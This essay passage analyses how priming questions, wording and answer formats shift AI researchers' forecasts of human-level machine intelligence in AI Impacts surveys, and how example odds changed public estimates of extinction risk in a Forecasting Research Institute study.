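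Later experiments found that naming the parts of an event can make it seem less likely, which support theory implies should never happen. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, varied which parts they named. Naming typical examples made no difference, because people would have thought of them anyway, but naming atypical ones lowered the estimate. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease", though the two mean the same. Sloman and colleagues propose that people concentrate on the named examples instead of the ones they would have thought of, such as cancer and heart attacks, and pay little attention to "any other disease".

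Detail can also lower an estimate by making the description harder to take in. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which unpacking often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could easily have thought of the details themselves. In one case, people rated rolling a 2, 4 or 6 on a die as less likely than rolling an even number. Everyone knows which numbers on a die are even, so the list only makes the event sound more complicated. AI researchers are similarly familiar with well-known approaches to AI, so a list of 17 options could make HLMI seem more remote to them, even though nearly all the options are ways to help bring it about.

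These experiments asked about probabilities. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014), in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, asked how long a task would take, which is closer to asking for a date. They showed 152 Italian students a plain text and a formatted version of it, and asked how many minutes the students would need to format the plain text to match. The task was the same for everyone, but two of the three groups were asked a question that mentioned one part of it.

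| Part of the task named in the question | Average estimate in minutes |
|---|---|
| Adding italics and boldface (quick) | 6.24 |
| None | 8.48 |
| Adding special phonetic characters (slow) | 12.73 |

The average estimate was about twice as high when the question named the slow part as when it named the quick part. After the researchers adjusted for differences in computer skills, naming the quick part gave a statistically significant reduction compared with naming no part, but the increase from naming the slow part was not significant. Asking AI researchers first about something they expect to solve quickly, such as faster hardware, could therefore shorten their estimates for HLMI as a whole, and asking about something they expect to take decades could lengthen them.

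The position of the named step matters too. In another experiment, 101 students imagined that they had just been jogging and had to get ready for an evening out. The average estimate was 58 minutes when the question named no step, 74 minutes when it mentioned taking off the jogging clothes, and 49 minutes when it mentioned putting on the clothes they had chosen. Both steps are short and similar, but one comes at the start and the other at the end. A follow-up experiment suggests that people who started from the first step pictured the process in more detail, presumably because most of it was still ahead of them. Naming steps that people normally think of, such as taking a shower, had no reliable effect.

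If the same holds for HLMI, asking experts what researchers need to do next should give later dates than asking about the final step before machines can do most human professions. The most important options would be those respondents would not have thought of themselves. Machine learning researchers need no reminder of neural networks, but few would have brought up whole brain emulation.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues gave people the parts of a task, whereas Justin Kruger and Matt Evans had earlier asked people to name the parts themselves. Participants who listed everyone they planned to buy a present for expected their Christmas shopping to take more days than did participants who gave an estimate straight away. An open priming question, which asks experts to write down what HLMI would require, resembles the shopping list and might lengthen forecasts. The tick-box list in the 2012–2013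 poll resembles the formatting question, and its effect would depend on which items it listed.

### The inside view and the outside view

Detail also affects what kind of evidence people use. Daniel Kahneman's standard illustration is a group he joined to write a textbook. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he recalls that the members first expected to finish in about two years. He then asked the group's curriculum expert, Seymour, how similar groups had fared. Seymour said about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years, figures Kahneman repeats in the *McKinsey Quarterly*. Seymour also rated the group slightly below average, according to *The outside view*, an online chapter by Jason Collins. The textbook took eight years, and nobody ever used it.

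The first estimate took the inside view, which starts from the details of the case, such as the plan, the people and the progress so far. Seymour's second answer took the outside view, which starts from how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that people tend to treat a problem as unique and neglect the statistics of past cases. Forecasts made this way are too optimistic because they are based on plans and scenarios. A plan usually includes the steps that lead to success and leaves out unlikely events that could cause a delay. When there are many such events, some delay is likely.

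Seymour already knew how the other groups had fared, but his first estimate was about as optimistic as everyone else's. He used that knowledge only after a question directed him to it. The question in effect primed him, and it made his forecast much longer. Asking experts which approaches will lead to HLMI directs them to the details instead, and if they respond by constructing a plan, their dates should move earlier.

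The textbook group was forecasting its own project, but few respondents to a timing survey plan to build HLMI themselves. The outside view is also less clear for HLMI, since nobody has built it before. A respondent could compare it with other large engineering projects, scientific problems that took a century, or earlier milestones in AI, and these comparisons suggest very different dates.

The inside view doesn't always give shorter estimates, either. Research that Hadjichristidis and colleagues cite found that thinking concretely about a task shortens estimates when people concentrate on their plans and lengthens them when they concentrate on obstacles. It also suggests that hypothetical tasks make people think of plans, while real ones make them think of obstacles. The complexity of the task may matter too. *Reversals of task duration estimates* (2014) is about tasks that other people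 do, such as a colleague writing a report. Thinking about *how* the person would do the task, rather than *why*, shortened estimates for simple tasks and lengthened them for complex ones. Building a machine that can do most human jobs is about as complex as tasks get, so on this evidence, asking how to build it could well lead to later dates. I'd give the distinction between plans and obstacles more weight than either general rule, since it can account for both results.

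### When examples redefine the target

A priming question can also change how respondents interpret the timing question. AI Impacts defines HLMI in terms of "every task", and nobody can go through every task before answering. Respondents have to judge from the tasks that come to mind, which can come from an earlier question. If they have just read about translating a letter and transcribing a speech, they may take "every task" to mean tasks like these.

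*Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, tests how the choice of examples affects probability judgments. In one question, participants judged how likely an Italian businessman was to travel next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". In another version, the cities were Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. Both questions cover all European cities, but across four experiments with 1,115 participants, varied examples led to higher probabilities than similar ones. In the largest experiment, which used cars and illnesses instead of cities, the averages were equivalent to about 66% for varied examples and 60% for similar ones.

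Some participants had misread the question. When 102 people judged whether particular cases would fulfill a prediction, such as a vacation in Denmark for a prediction about European countries, those who had seen similar examples made more mistakes. The misreading was clear for three of the twelve categories, all with vague boundaries: a present for a mother, a scientific field and an organized family activity. But varied examples also raised the probabilities for categories that people had understood correctly, so misreading can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also tested whether varied examples raised the probabilities by bringing more kinds of cases to mind, and found no evidence for this.

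In a timing survey, the direction of the effect depends on whether the milestone requires *any* of the cases or *all* of them. The businessman needs to visit only one European city, so the trip seems less likely if the respondent considers fewer cities. AI Impacts defines HLMI as requiring machines to do every task, so considering fewer tasks should make the forecast date earlier. Especially hard examples, such as running a school or doing original mathematics, could still push the date back by making the typical task seem harder. This might explain part of the gap between forecasts for HLMI and for full automation of labor (FAOL).

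This mechanism causes the most trouble for a survey designer because, unlike someone who just imagines HLMI more vividly, someone who has narrowed "every task" to office work is giving a date for a different milestone.

### A worked example: five obstacles or five routes

Simple arithmetic shows how far apart two reasonable priming questions could push the same expert. Suppose one question asks the expert to think of five obstacles, all of which researchers must overcome before HLMI arrives. The expert gives each an 80% chance of being overcome within 25 years. If the obstacles are independent, meaning that success with one says nothing about the others, the chance of overcoming all five is:

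0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

The other question asks for five routes to HLMI, any one of which would be enough. The expert gives each a 20% chance of succeeding within 25 years. HLMI fails to arrive only if every route fails, so the chance that it arrives is:

1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.67

We can turn these probabilities into dates if we assume that, until HLMI arrives, its chance of arriving is the same each year. If *F* is the probability that it arrives within 25 years, the median wait is 25 × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *F*). This gives about 44 years for the obstacles and 15.5 years for the routes. An expert who seems cautiously hopeful about each obstacle ends up with a date 28 years later than one who is doubtful about each route.

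The 44-year figure depends partly on that assumption. If each *obstacle* has a constant yearly chance of being overcome, the yearly chance of HLMI starts low, while several obstacles remain, and rises as they are overcome. The median wait is then about 32 years. The median for the routes stays at 15.5 years, so the gap is smaller but still there.

Whether the obstacles and routes are independent matters far more. More computing power or research funding would help with several obstacles at once, and a single discovery might remove two of them. The routes are also linked, because a gap in our understanding of intelligence could block all five. In the extreme case, either all five obstacles are overcome or none are, and the same is true of the five routes succeeding, so the probabilities are 80% for the obstacles and 20% for the routes.

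| | Chance within 25 years | Median wait with a constant yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Five obstacles, independent | 33% | 44 years |
| Five routes, independent | 67% | 15.5 years |
| Five obstacles, all or none overcome | 80% | 11 years |
| Five routes, all or none successful | 20% | 78 years |

The obstacles now give the earlier date instead of the later one. The truth for HLMI presumably lies between the extremes, but nobody knows where, so an expert can't use the arithmetic to decide which list to trust.

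Real respondents may not multiply probabilities at all. A priming question seldom asks for a probability for each part, and even people who have such numbers don't necessarily combine them correctly. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky conclude from the unpacking effect that people form a single overall impression of an event and judge that, rather than adding up its parts. An expert who has just found five obstacles "probably solvable" might get the impression that HLMI is probably solvable too, and give something close to 80%. Considering five routes that each look unlikely to work might leave the impression that HLMI is unlikely. Respondents who judge this way would give roughly the same answers as if the parts all succeeded or failed together, and a list of obstacles could lead them to forecast earlier dates.

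Both lists also describe the same problem incompletely, because there may be several ways around an obstacle, and a route has obstacles of its own. If an obstacle can be overcome in either of two independent ways, each with a 55% chance of working, the chance of overcoming it is about 80%. An expert who thinks of only one way would put it at 55%, and with five such obstacles would put the chance of HLMI within 25 years at 5% instead of 33%. An expert can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough necessary steps, or inevitable by listing enough possible routes.

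Whether reflection moves experts' dates earlier or later therefore depends on what the question gives them to reflect on and how they combine it. Most of these mechanisms suggest that the mostly hopeful list in the 2012–2013 poll moved dates earlier, but the studies in which atypical or long-winded lists lowered probabilities suggest the opposite.

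## Surveys that ask about particular jobs or tasks first

AI researchers who first estimate when a few particular jobs will be automated give a much later date for the automation of all work than researchers asked directly about "every task". In three surveys by AI Impacts, the gap ranged from 69 to 104 years. AI Impacts assigned the two versions at random, so these surveys are better evidence on priming than the 2012–2013 poll, which had no control group. But the versions also differ in other ways, and AI Impacts doesn't know which difference explains the gap.

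### Two versions of one survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the first survey in 2016 and reported it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They invited 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 responded. AI Impacts repeated the survey with nearly the same questions in 2022, and 738 people responded. In 2023 it added four more conferences and journals and got 2,778 responses.

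AI Impacts keeps its survey short by giving each person only some of the questions. According to its *FAQ* on methods, most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents, selected at random. AI Impacts also chooses at random who is asked when HLMI will arrive, which it defines strictly as covering "every task", and who is asked when FAOL will arrive. Grace and colleagues consider the two milestones very similar. An occupation is arguably just a complex task or a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job.

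In the HLMI version, respondents read the definition and an instruction to assume no major disruption to science, and then only have to give three numbers.

The FAOL version takes longer, as AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows. Respondents first read a definition of a fully automatable occupation and estimate when four occupations will meet it: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to meet it, and estimate when it will. The survey defines FAOL and asks when it will happen only after each respondent has given fifteen numbers, three for each of the five occupations.

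In 2016, the HLMI group got the HLMI question directly after the consent page, under the heading "1 of 7". Questions about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, came at "5 of 7". AI Impacts (2022) put the HLMI question in the same place, so in both surveys these respondents dated HLMI before answering questions about any particular task or job. The same may not hold for 2023, when the organizers made "some changes to the order and flow of the questions" (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

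### How far apart the dates are

Grace and colleagues give these dates, which they read off the averaged probability curves:

| Survey | Answers (HLMI, FAOL) | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259, 97 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 461, 202 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 1,714, 774 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 |

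They also give 2138 for the 2016 FAOL date, which makes no practical difference. The 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL are 75 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, but the 10% dates are only 10 to 21 years apart. The 50% date for FAOL is much less stable than the one for HLMI. Between 2016 and 2022 it moved 28 years later, while the HLMI date moved by one year. Over the next year it moved 48 years earlier, while the HLMI date moved by 13.

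Small groups explain some of this instability, and the curves probably explain some more. In the fixed-years format, respondents give no probability for anything more than 50 years away, so a date like 2116 depends heavily on the shape of the curve that the analysts fit to the answers. The raw answers avoid this problem. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the 2023 medians:

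| What respondents gave | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The gap is therefore in the answers themselves, not just in the curves. The FAOL group's median answer for a 10% chance was 40 years, twice the HLMI group's median answer for a 50% chance.

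The answers about single occupations are even stranger. In 2016 the FAOL group put a 50% chance of automating the job of AI researcher between 80 and 124 years away, depending on where the respondents had been undergraduates. The HLMI group expected machines to do *every* task, presumably including AI research, within 45 years. In 2023 the FAOL group expected the jobs of surgeon and AI researcher to be automated later than the HLMI group expected machines to do every task. Machines can't do every task before they can do the tasks in a particular job, so the two groups must have pictured different things, or at least one group hadn't thought the matter through.

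Readers of the surveys seldom hear about this. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cite the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. To address this, Adamczewski pools the two groups with equal weight, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. Pooling stops people from picking whichever date they prefer, but it also averages over an unexplained difference.

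### What random assignment can settle

Respondents received one version or the other at random, so the two groups should have had much the same optimism, knowledge and background. The differences are too large, and the groups too big, for chance to be a serious explanation. Selective skipping is not a serious explanation either, since at least 90% of the people who saw each question answered it. Something in the FAOL version makes AI researchers give later dates than they would have given for HLMI.

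Random assignment can't show what that something is, because each group got a whole package:

| | HLMI version | FAOL version |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must be able to do | Every task | Every occupation |
| What respondents date beforehand | Nothing in 2016 and 2022 | Four given occupations and one they name |
| Instruction to assume no major disruption to science | Yes | No |
| Instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption | Once | Twice |
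| Longest period in the fixed-years format | 40 years | 50 years |

The last difference began as a mistake in 2016, and AI Impacts kept it so that the surveys would remain comparable. It is too small to matter much here. Any of the other differences could have contributed to the gap, and some could have partly offset others. For example, if the word "occupation" added 90 years and the examples subtracted 20, the gap would be 70 years, and a reader who attributed it to the examples would wrongly conclude that they made forecasts later.

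AI Impacts could isolate the effect of asking about the five occupations first by asking a random half of the FAOL group for the FAOL date before the occupations. Both halves would get the same definition and instructions, so any difference between them would come from the order. None of the three surveys did this. In 2016 Grace and colleagues compared the two answer formats in pilot studies and in the survey itself, but they describe a single rough order of questions for everyone.

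### Weighing the explanations

Grace and colleagues write in the October 2025 journal version of their paper on the 2023 survey, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." Their January 2024 preprint discusses more possible causes, some of which seem more likely than others given the survey's other results.

One possibility is that thinking through specific examples changed what respondents expected overall. This is the explanation that would make the FAOL version a successful priming question, at least in the sense of moving the date. Its sequence of questions leads people to the hardest case they can think of, and someone who has just put the last occupation 80 years away can hardly put full automation 40 years away. The HLMI version doesn't prompt people to search for such a case.

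The changes between 2022 and 2023 fit this account. Grace and colleagues compared the two years in the fixed-probabilities format, using trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers. The wait for a 50% chance of FAOL shortened by about 38 years. It shortened by 32 years for the occupation that respondents had named as one of the last to be automated, 22 for AI researcher, six for surgeon, three for retail salesperson and almost none for truck driver. The change for FAOL was closest to those for the hardest jobs, as one would expect if respondents had those jobs in mind when they dated it. But distant dates can also shift by more years, so the pattern doesn't prove that one answer led to the other.

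The late date for AI researcher is harder to explain this way. Respondents gave it in the first set of questions, before they were asked about the last occupation, and it was already later than the HLMI date. So searching for the hardest job can't have produced the whole gap, although thinking about a difficult job in any detail might still have contributed.

AI Impacts has also run one small experiment with examples. In 2023 it asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, and gave a random half of the respondents an extra example of such research, on bias in AI models. Among 1,329 people this made almost no difference (Cohen's *d* was −0.03). Adding one example to a list of four is a much smaller change than asking someone to estimate dates for five occupations, and the question was about priorities rather than dates, so we can't conclude much more than that examples don't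 always affect answers.

Another explanation is that respondents understood "tasks" and "occupations" differently. Grace and colleagues suggest, from their experience of testing the questions, that people might think of physical work when they consider occupations but not when they consider tasks. The other answers give this little support, because the machine learning researchers surveyed apparently expected jobs like their own to outlast most manual ones. In 2023 they expected machines to install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, sooner than they expected HLMI. When asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, they most often named one in computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77).

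It seems more likely that "task" suggests something narrow with a clear end, while "occupation" also covers responsibilities that nobody has written down. The 2023 survey allows a rough comparison. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could carry out a machine learning study and write it up for a leading conference within 19 years. Their date for the *job* of AI researcher was later than their 27-year estimate for solving a long-standing problem in mathematics. The study and the job are both concrete and in the same field, so concreteness alone doesn't produce late dates. The job also includes choosing what to study and supervising other people, which a respondent might leave out of "every task" but include in "every occupation".

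The instruction about disruption is easier to test, because we can calculate how much disruption respondents would have to expect. Suppose that HLMI and FAOL were the same event and that the two versions differed only in this instruction. The chance of the event within ten years must be at least the chance of no disruption multiplied by the chance of the event if there is none:

P(event) ≥ P(no disruption) × P(event, if no disruption)

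According to Adamczewski, the average answer for ten years was 6.0% in the FAOL group, which was free to consider disruption, and 18.3% in the HLMI group, which was told to assume there would be none. If this difference in instructions explained the whole gap, the chance of no disruption could be at most 6.0/18.3, or about 33%. The average respondent would then have to see roughly a two-in-three chance that a war, a collapse or something similar would seriously interrupt science by 2033. The answers for 20 years, 12.3% and 34.7%, give almost the same figure. This estimate is approximate because it combines averages from two groups, but few AI researchers can have been that pessimistic. The missing instruction might explain some of the gap, but surely not most of it.

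Finally, respondents may have dated the *adoption* of full automation rather than its feasibility. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works, and employers could take decades to replace people with machines that already do the work better. But the FAOL group was told twice to ignore adoption, and seems to have done so for individual jobs. In 2016 it expected truck driving to become automatable by 2027 and retail sales by 2031, which would have been very fast for actual replacement. Respondents would have had to follow the instruction for the first few jobs and forget it by the last question. Some may have done so, since only the last question uses the phrase "full automation of labor".

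The best explanations for the later FAOL date seem to be that "task" and "occupation" mean different things and that respondents search for the hardest job. The two may well reinforce each other. A respondent who takes "occupation" to include open-ended responsibilities will find harder examples, and those examples will draw more attention to the responsibilities. If so, the FAOL version also changed the milestone respondents had in mind, and their later date is not a correction of the HLMI date.

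### Tests that the existing data allow

Jeffrey Heninger, who worked at AI Impacts during the 2022 and 2023 surveys, has proposed a way to check whether examples influence the dates people give for HLMI. Besides forecasting HLMI or FAOL, respondents estimate when AI will be able to do a few narrower tasks, which AI Impacts chooses at random. In 2023 each person got four tasks from a list of 39, so some got hard ones, such as proving publishable mathematical theorems, while others got only easy ones. If the people with harder tasks also gave later dates for HLMI, the tasks must have influenced them, because the assignment was random.

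The list varies enough for this to work. Respondents expected six of the 39 tasks to take more than ten years to reach a 50% chance. If every set of four tasks was equally likely, the chance of getting at least one of those six was:

1 − (33/39 × 32/38 × 31/37 × 30/36) = 0.50

The HLMI group would therefore split into two halves of about 860 people each. This would give an analyst about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, less than half the size of the question-order effect that Klein and colleagues replicated. In practice the analysis would be somewhat less sensitive, because the two answer formats need separate treatment and a few respondents give enormous numbers of years.

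The test makes sense only if respondents gave dates for the tasks before giving one for HLMI. In 2016 and 2022 they answered about HLMI first, so the task questions shouldn't have influenced their HLMI dates, and those surveys could serve as a check on the method. For 2023, the analyst would first have to confirm the order, using the map AI Impacts has published of the paths through the questionnaire.

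The test compares hard examples with easy ones, so it could show whether people take "every task" to mean tasks like those they have just read about. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether seeing examples at all changes answers, because every HLMI respondent would have seen some. It also couldn't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL in 2016 and 2022, when the HLMI group hadn't yet seen any tasks.

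The order of the questions also matters for interpreting the best-known result of the 2023 survey, the 13-year drop in the HLMI date. If respondents dated tasks before HLMI in 2023 but not in 2022, the change in order could have caused part of the drop. They expected most of the tasks to become feasible within ten years, which might have made "every task" seem closer. Progress in AI is the more obvious cause, since the survey followed the launch of ChatGPT and the FAOL date also fell sharply. Both could have contributed, and Heninger's test would help to measure how much of the drop came from asking about tasks first.

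Neither the journal paper nor Adamczewski's reanalysis reports such a comparison, but anyone could run it because the anonymized answers are public. AI Impacts began a fourth survey in 2024, which could provide another dataset, but its results were unpublished as of October 2025.

The 2016 questionnaire contains an even more direct experiment on reflection, apparently by accident. A random tenth of respondents saw an optional box, directly below the HLMI question, for listing the considerations that had been important in their answers. AI Impacts meant it to collect reasons, but people who noticed the box before answering may have thought harder about the date. Comparing the dates of respondents who got the box with everyone else's would test whether asking for reasons changes a forecast, but a tenth of 259 answers is about 26, far too few to detect anything but a huge effect.

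The surveys also include a question that would make a good priming question if it came first. It asks researchers which area of AI they have worked in longest, for how long, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. A researcher who has seen a quarter of the distance covered in five years can project another fifteen for the rest at the same pace. In 2023 the median projection from these answers was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years until a 50% chance of HLMI. In 2016 the question came after the one about HLMI, so it couldn't have primed anyone. Putting it first for a random half of the respondents would show whether thinking about the progress they had seen changed their forecasts.

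### Other surveys with preparatory questions

For a 2017 paper on technological unemployment, Toby Walsh asked experts about the automation of particular occupations before asking about HLMI. Grace and colleagues describe his HLMI question as almost identical to their own. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among robotics experts. The comparable year was 2057 in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, which did not ask its HLMI group about occupations first.

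A difference of four to eight years is much smaller than the gap between HLMI and FAOL. If thinking about jobs were enough to add seventy years, Walsh's experts should have given dates in the next century. This counts against the simplest version of the priming explanation and is consistent with the wording of the milestone explaining much of the gap. But Walsh's respondents judged whether occupations were at risk of automation and did not have to search for the last occupation to be automated. That search may matter more than thinking about jobs in general. The surveys also sampled different people. In the 2016 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74, so a different mix of nationalities could easily hide a priming effect or create the appearance of one.

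In 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked AI practitioners when machines would be able to automate increasing shares of human tasks. Respondents don't have to imagine "every task" at once, but each answer limits the next. Machines can't automate nearly all tasks before they automate half of them, so a respondent who gives a late date for the lower share has to give an even later one for the higher. To find out whether the earlier questions change the final date, a survey designer would need a randomly chosen group that skips them.

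*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues. They contacted 2,652 researchers who had published at the two conferences covered by the first AI Impacts survey, and 524 took part. The survey asked when machines would collectively be able to perform "almost all economically relevant tasks", which the paper calls human-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This definition is less demanding than AI Impacts' definition of HLMI because it covers only "almost all" such tasks and leaves out tasks that nobody pays for. AI Impacts warns that the new wording makes much of the data hard to compare with its own surveys.

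Zhang and colleagues also recontacted people who had answered in 2016, and could match 49 of them individually. Markus Anderljung, a member of the team, pointed out in the discussion of *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) that these people got the exact question they had answered three years earlier. Asking the same people the same question is a good way to find out whether opinions have changed, because it removes differences in wording and in who responds. The same approach could test priming if half of the recontacted group got a priming question first. Controlling for each person's earlier answer would then remove much of the disagreement between experts that makes an effect hard to see in small samples.

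## Numbers, scenarios and answer formats shown with the question

AI researchers give much later dates for HLMI when a survey asks them for probabilities than when it asks them for years. In 2023 the difference was 17 years, although both groups read the same definition. In another experiment, members of the public lowered their estimates of the risk of human extinction by a factor of more than half a million after seeing a few example odds. Nobody in either case had to think about what the event would require. If a priming question includes numbers or comes with a different answer format, a survey designer could easily mistake these effects for the effect of reflection.

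### One belief in two answer formats

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of the two formats and uses it throughout the survey to avoid confusion. For HLMI, defined as machines that can do every task, Grace and colleagues put the 50% date 34 years away (about 2057) in the fixed-years format and 17 years away (about 2040) in the fixed-probabilities format. The published date of 2047 weights the two formats equally. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in the earlier surveys.

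Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. In the fixed-probabilities format, the researcher writes 5, 20 and 50. In the fixed-years format, the researcher gives the chances of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years. If we join the researcher's three points with straight lines, these are about 23%, 50% and 77%, which describe the same belief.

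The years in this example are the median answers that Adamczewski lists for the fixed-probabilities group in 2023. Respondents were assigned a format at random, so the other group's median answers should have been close to 23%, 50% and 77%, but they were far lower.

| Period | Chance implied by the fixed-probabilities medians | Median answer in the fixed-years format |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 23% | 10% |
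| 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | 77% | 50% |

The fixed-years group gave a 50% chance only at 40 years, twice the fixed-probabilities group's 20 years. This difference appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. Answers also differed by format for the job of retail salesperson, a less vague milestone than "every task". The median fixed-years answer was a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of fixed-probabilities respondents put the 50% year at 2043 or earlier.

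Nobody has established the cause, but it may lie in what each format asks respondents to fill in. Asking how many years it will take for the chance to reach 90% assumes that it will reach 90%. A respondent who doubts this can write 0% in the fixed-years format, and at least 15% of the group did so for the ten-year period. In the fixed-probabilities format, the same person has to give an enormous number of years. The mean answer for a 90% chance was about 457,000 years, so some respondents did this. Other doubters may have given a date they didn't really believe in.

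The numbers in the question could also act as anchors, or as hints about which answers are reasonable. Someone who sees periods of 10, 20 and 40 years may keep the first two percentages low to leave room for the third. Someone who has just written 5 years for a 10% chance may start from that figure when choosing the 50% year and adjust too little. Both habits would make the fixed-years dates later than the others. AI Impacts could check for the first by showing some respondents periods of 20, 40 and 80 years. If the choice of periods didn't matter, the answers for 20 and 40 years would stay the same.

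Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format gives better forecasts. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, treat this as a general problem in forecasting. A researcher can ask for the probability that a quantity falls in a given range, or for the value that it has a given probability of staying below. Researchers can score both kinds of answer when the quantity soon becomes known, such as next month's inflation rate, but they can't do this for HLMI.

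Seventeen years is a large effect for these surveys. It exceeds the 13 years by which the HLMI forecast moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the 11 years by which respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI sooner than the rest. But even the later of the two 2023 dates, 34 years away, was nearer than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so the move toward earlier dates doesn't depend on the format.

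Müller and Bostrom used only the fixed-probabilities format. If that format had the same effect on their respondents, their median of 2040 for a machine that can do most human professions was earlier than it would have been with the other format, whatever effect the priming question had.

### Example odds and the risk of extinction

The most dramatic effect was on the public's estimates of risk, rather than on experts' estimates or forecasts of dates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chance of human extinction and other disasters. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) introduced the results. Alongside the tournament, the institute asked members of the public some of the same questions. Williams, in a post written with the institute, describes them as college graduates, largely from the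 United Kingdom and the United States.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains the experiment in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute recruited several hundred people through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants. Their median estimates were a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 5% chance that anything would. The institute then went back to the same people, showed them eight or ten examples of unlikely events with known probabilities, and asked again.

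| Human extinction by 2100 | First median | Median after the examples | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

Months of argument apparently changed forecasts in the tournament much less than a short list of numbers changed them in the other sample, though the two samples aren't directly comparable. Tournament participants could win money for persuasive explanations. The AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger warns that news during those months may have been partly responsible.

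AI Impacts points out that respondents who saw the list of examples, which included a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, also had to answer in the form "1-in-X". Commenters on the institute's announcement disagree about which of these two changes mattered more. One argues that people meet percentages mostly in contests that either side could win, such as elections, and long odds in lotteries, so 0.1% feels low and one in a thousand feels high. Another expects the examples to matter more and proposes a test. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as death by lightning at 0.0003%, and the other would answer in odds after seeing common ones, such as a coin landing tails, at 1 in 2. The first group's estimates should be lower if the examples are responsible, and the second group's should be lower if the odds format is.

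A third difference is that these people had already answered once. Respondents look for the reason behind a question, so being asked again with a page of tiny probabilities may suggest to them that their first answer was too high. Showing the examples to a randomly chosen group the first time they are asked would rule out this explanation.

Karger tried the examples because people often can't tell small probabilities apart. Someone who says 2% may mean only that the event is very unlikely, and might just as readily have said one in 300,000. Karger mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on a podcast that she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction, and then put the chance at about 15%. If people use numbers this loosely, examples might help them find the number that matches their opinion.

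The example probabilities might also anchor respondents. When the institute later removed the lowest probabilities from the list and asked members of the public again, several chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thinks they may be badly miscalibrated, or may be trying to convey that they consider the risk very low. In either case, their answers depended more on the list than on any probability they had worked out, and a list that went down to one in a billion would presumably have drawn some answers of one in a billion.

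This matters to AI Impacts because the AI researchers it surveyed in 2016, 2022 and 2023 gave a median probability of at least 5% for human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. It doubts that they meant something much smaller. It argues that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% but felt obliged to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they all meant tiny fractions. Those who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher figures than those who had thought little, although thinking longer about a risk should bring other rare events to mind and lower people's estimates.

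The public sample weakens the first argument, because it did what AI Impacts finds hard to imagine. Its median for extinction from any cause was also 5%, and it ended at one in 15 million. The comparison by amount of thought is weakened by the fact that people who consider the risk high have more reason to think about it. But AI Impacts is right that the result comes from a single experiment and that the lower answers need not be more reliable. Karger said in the interview that the institute had not yet tried the examples on experts or superforecasters. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that an effect a thousand times smaller could still make a massive difference.

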